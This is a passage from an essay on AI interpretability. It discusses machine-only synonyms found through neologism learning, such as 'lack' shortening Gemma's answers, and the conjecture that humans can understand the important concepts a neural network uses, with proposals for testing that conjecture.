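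Some descriptions were less useful than this average suggests. One word made the model use "like" so often that any reader would notice, but the model's description of that word had only about a third of the intended effect. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model wrote that such answers were incomplete and "like a digital shrug", a familiar comparison that no one had asked for.

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word for one-sentence answers, and its suggestions included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) says these words are consistent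 for the model but make little sense to people.

Testing a description on a model cannot tell us whether people understand it, because "lack" passes the test but would mislead almost any reader. These experiments measured how the models behaved, and did not test whether people who learned a new word could predict what a model would do with it. Most of the trained words also stood for concepts people already had. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The smaller model learned to use it to some extent, but we don't know whether a person could.

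### Concepts beyond human understanding

A network might also use concepts that no comparison, example or new word could explain to us. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it affects what a network does, people don't already have it, and it cannot in practice be translated into terms they understand. In its strong form, their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a network that belongs to some suitable class. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of what is important. Both forms apply to people who have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory.

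They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, but they explain why it matters. If even the weak form is false, researchers who study mechanisms to make AI safe may need another method. If the principle is true, people can learn whatever machines discover about the world.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. The comparison supports less than it seems to, because a person could imitate a network by doing its multiplications by hand and still not understand it. To understand it, she would need a shorter description, and being able to imitate the network doesn't guarantee that one exists.

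It is hard to say what would count against the conjecture. If people fail to learn a concept, a defender can always blame the explanation or ask for more time, as Schut and colleagues reasonably did for the concept that one grandmaster missed. The conjecture also needs a definition of the systems it covers, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to others. Without one, a defender could exclude any system that seemed to be a counterexample.

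Researchers could make the weak form testable by fixing the conditions in advance. They would choose features that interventions have shown to be important, without first checking whether anyone can name them. They would give people a set amount of teaching, by any method, and then ask them to predict when each feature will be active and what will happen if someone changes it. If people still failed on most of the features with better teachers, better methods and more time, that would be good evidence against the conjecture. Success with selected concepts would be much weaker evidence for it. Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that another network could learn, so their experiment provides no evidence about the 97.6% of concepts they removed at that stage.

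"Most" also needs a measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance people can account for, but a small part of a network's activity can matter a great deal, as the J-space does in Claude. A better measure would be how much of the network's behaviour people can predict, including after interventions.

Prediction alone may still be too easy a test of understanding. A person can quickly learn that "lack" makes Gemma write less, and then predict its behaviour correctly without knowing why the word has that effect or which other words might share it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim similarly note that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, and they doubt that people will ever be able to reason about such cases. If researchers traced one of these effects through a network and found thousands of small causes that no one could summarise,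 the effect would be a better candidate for an alien concept than anything grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero.
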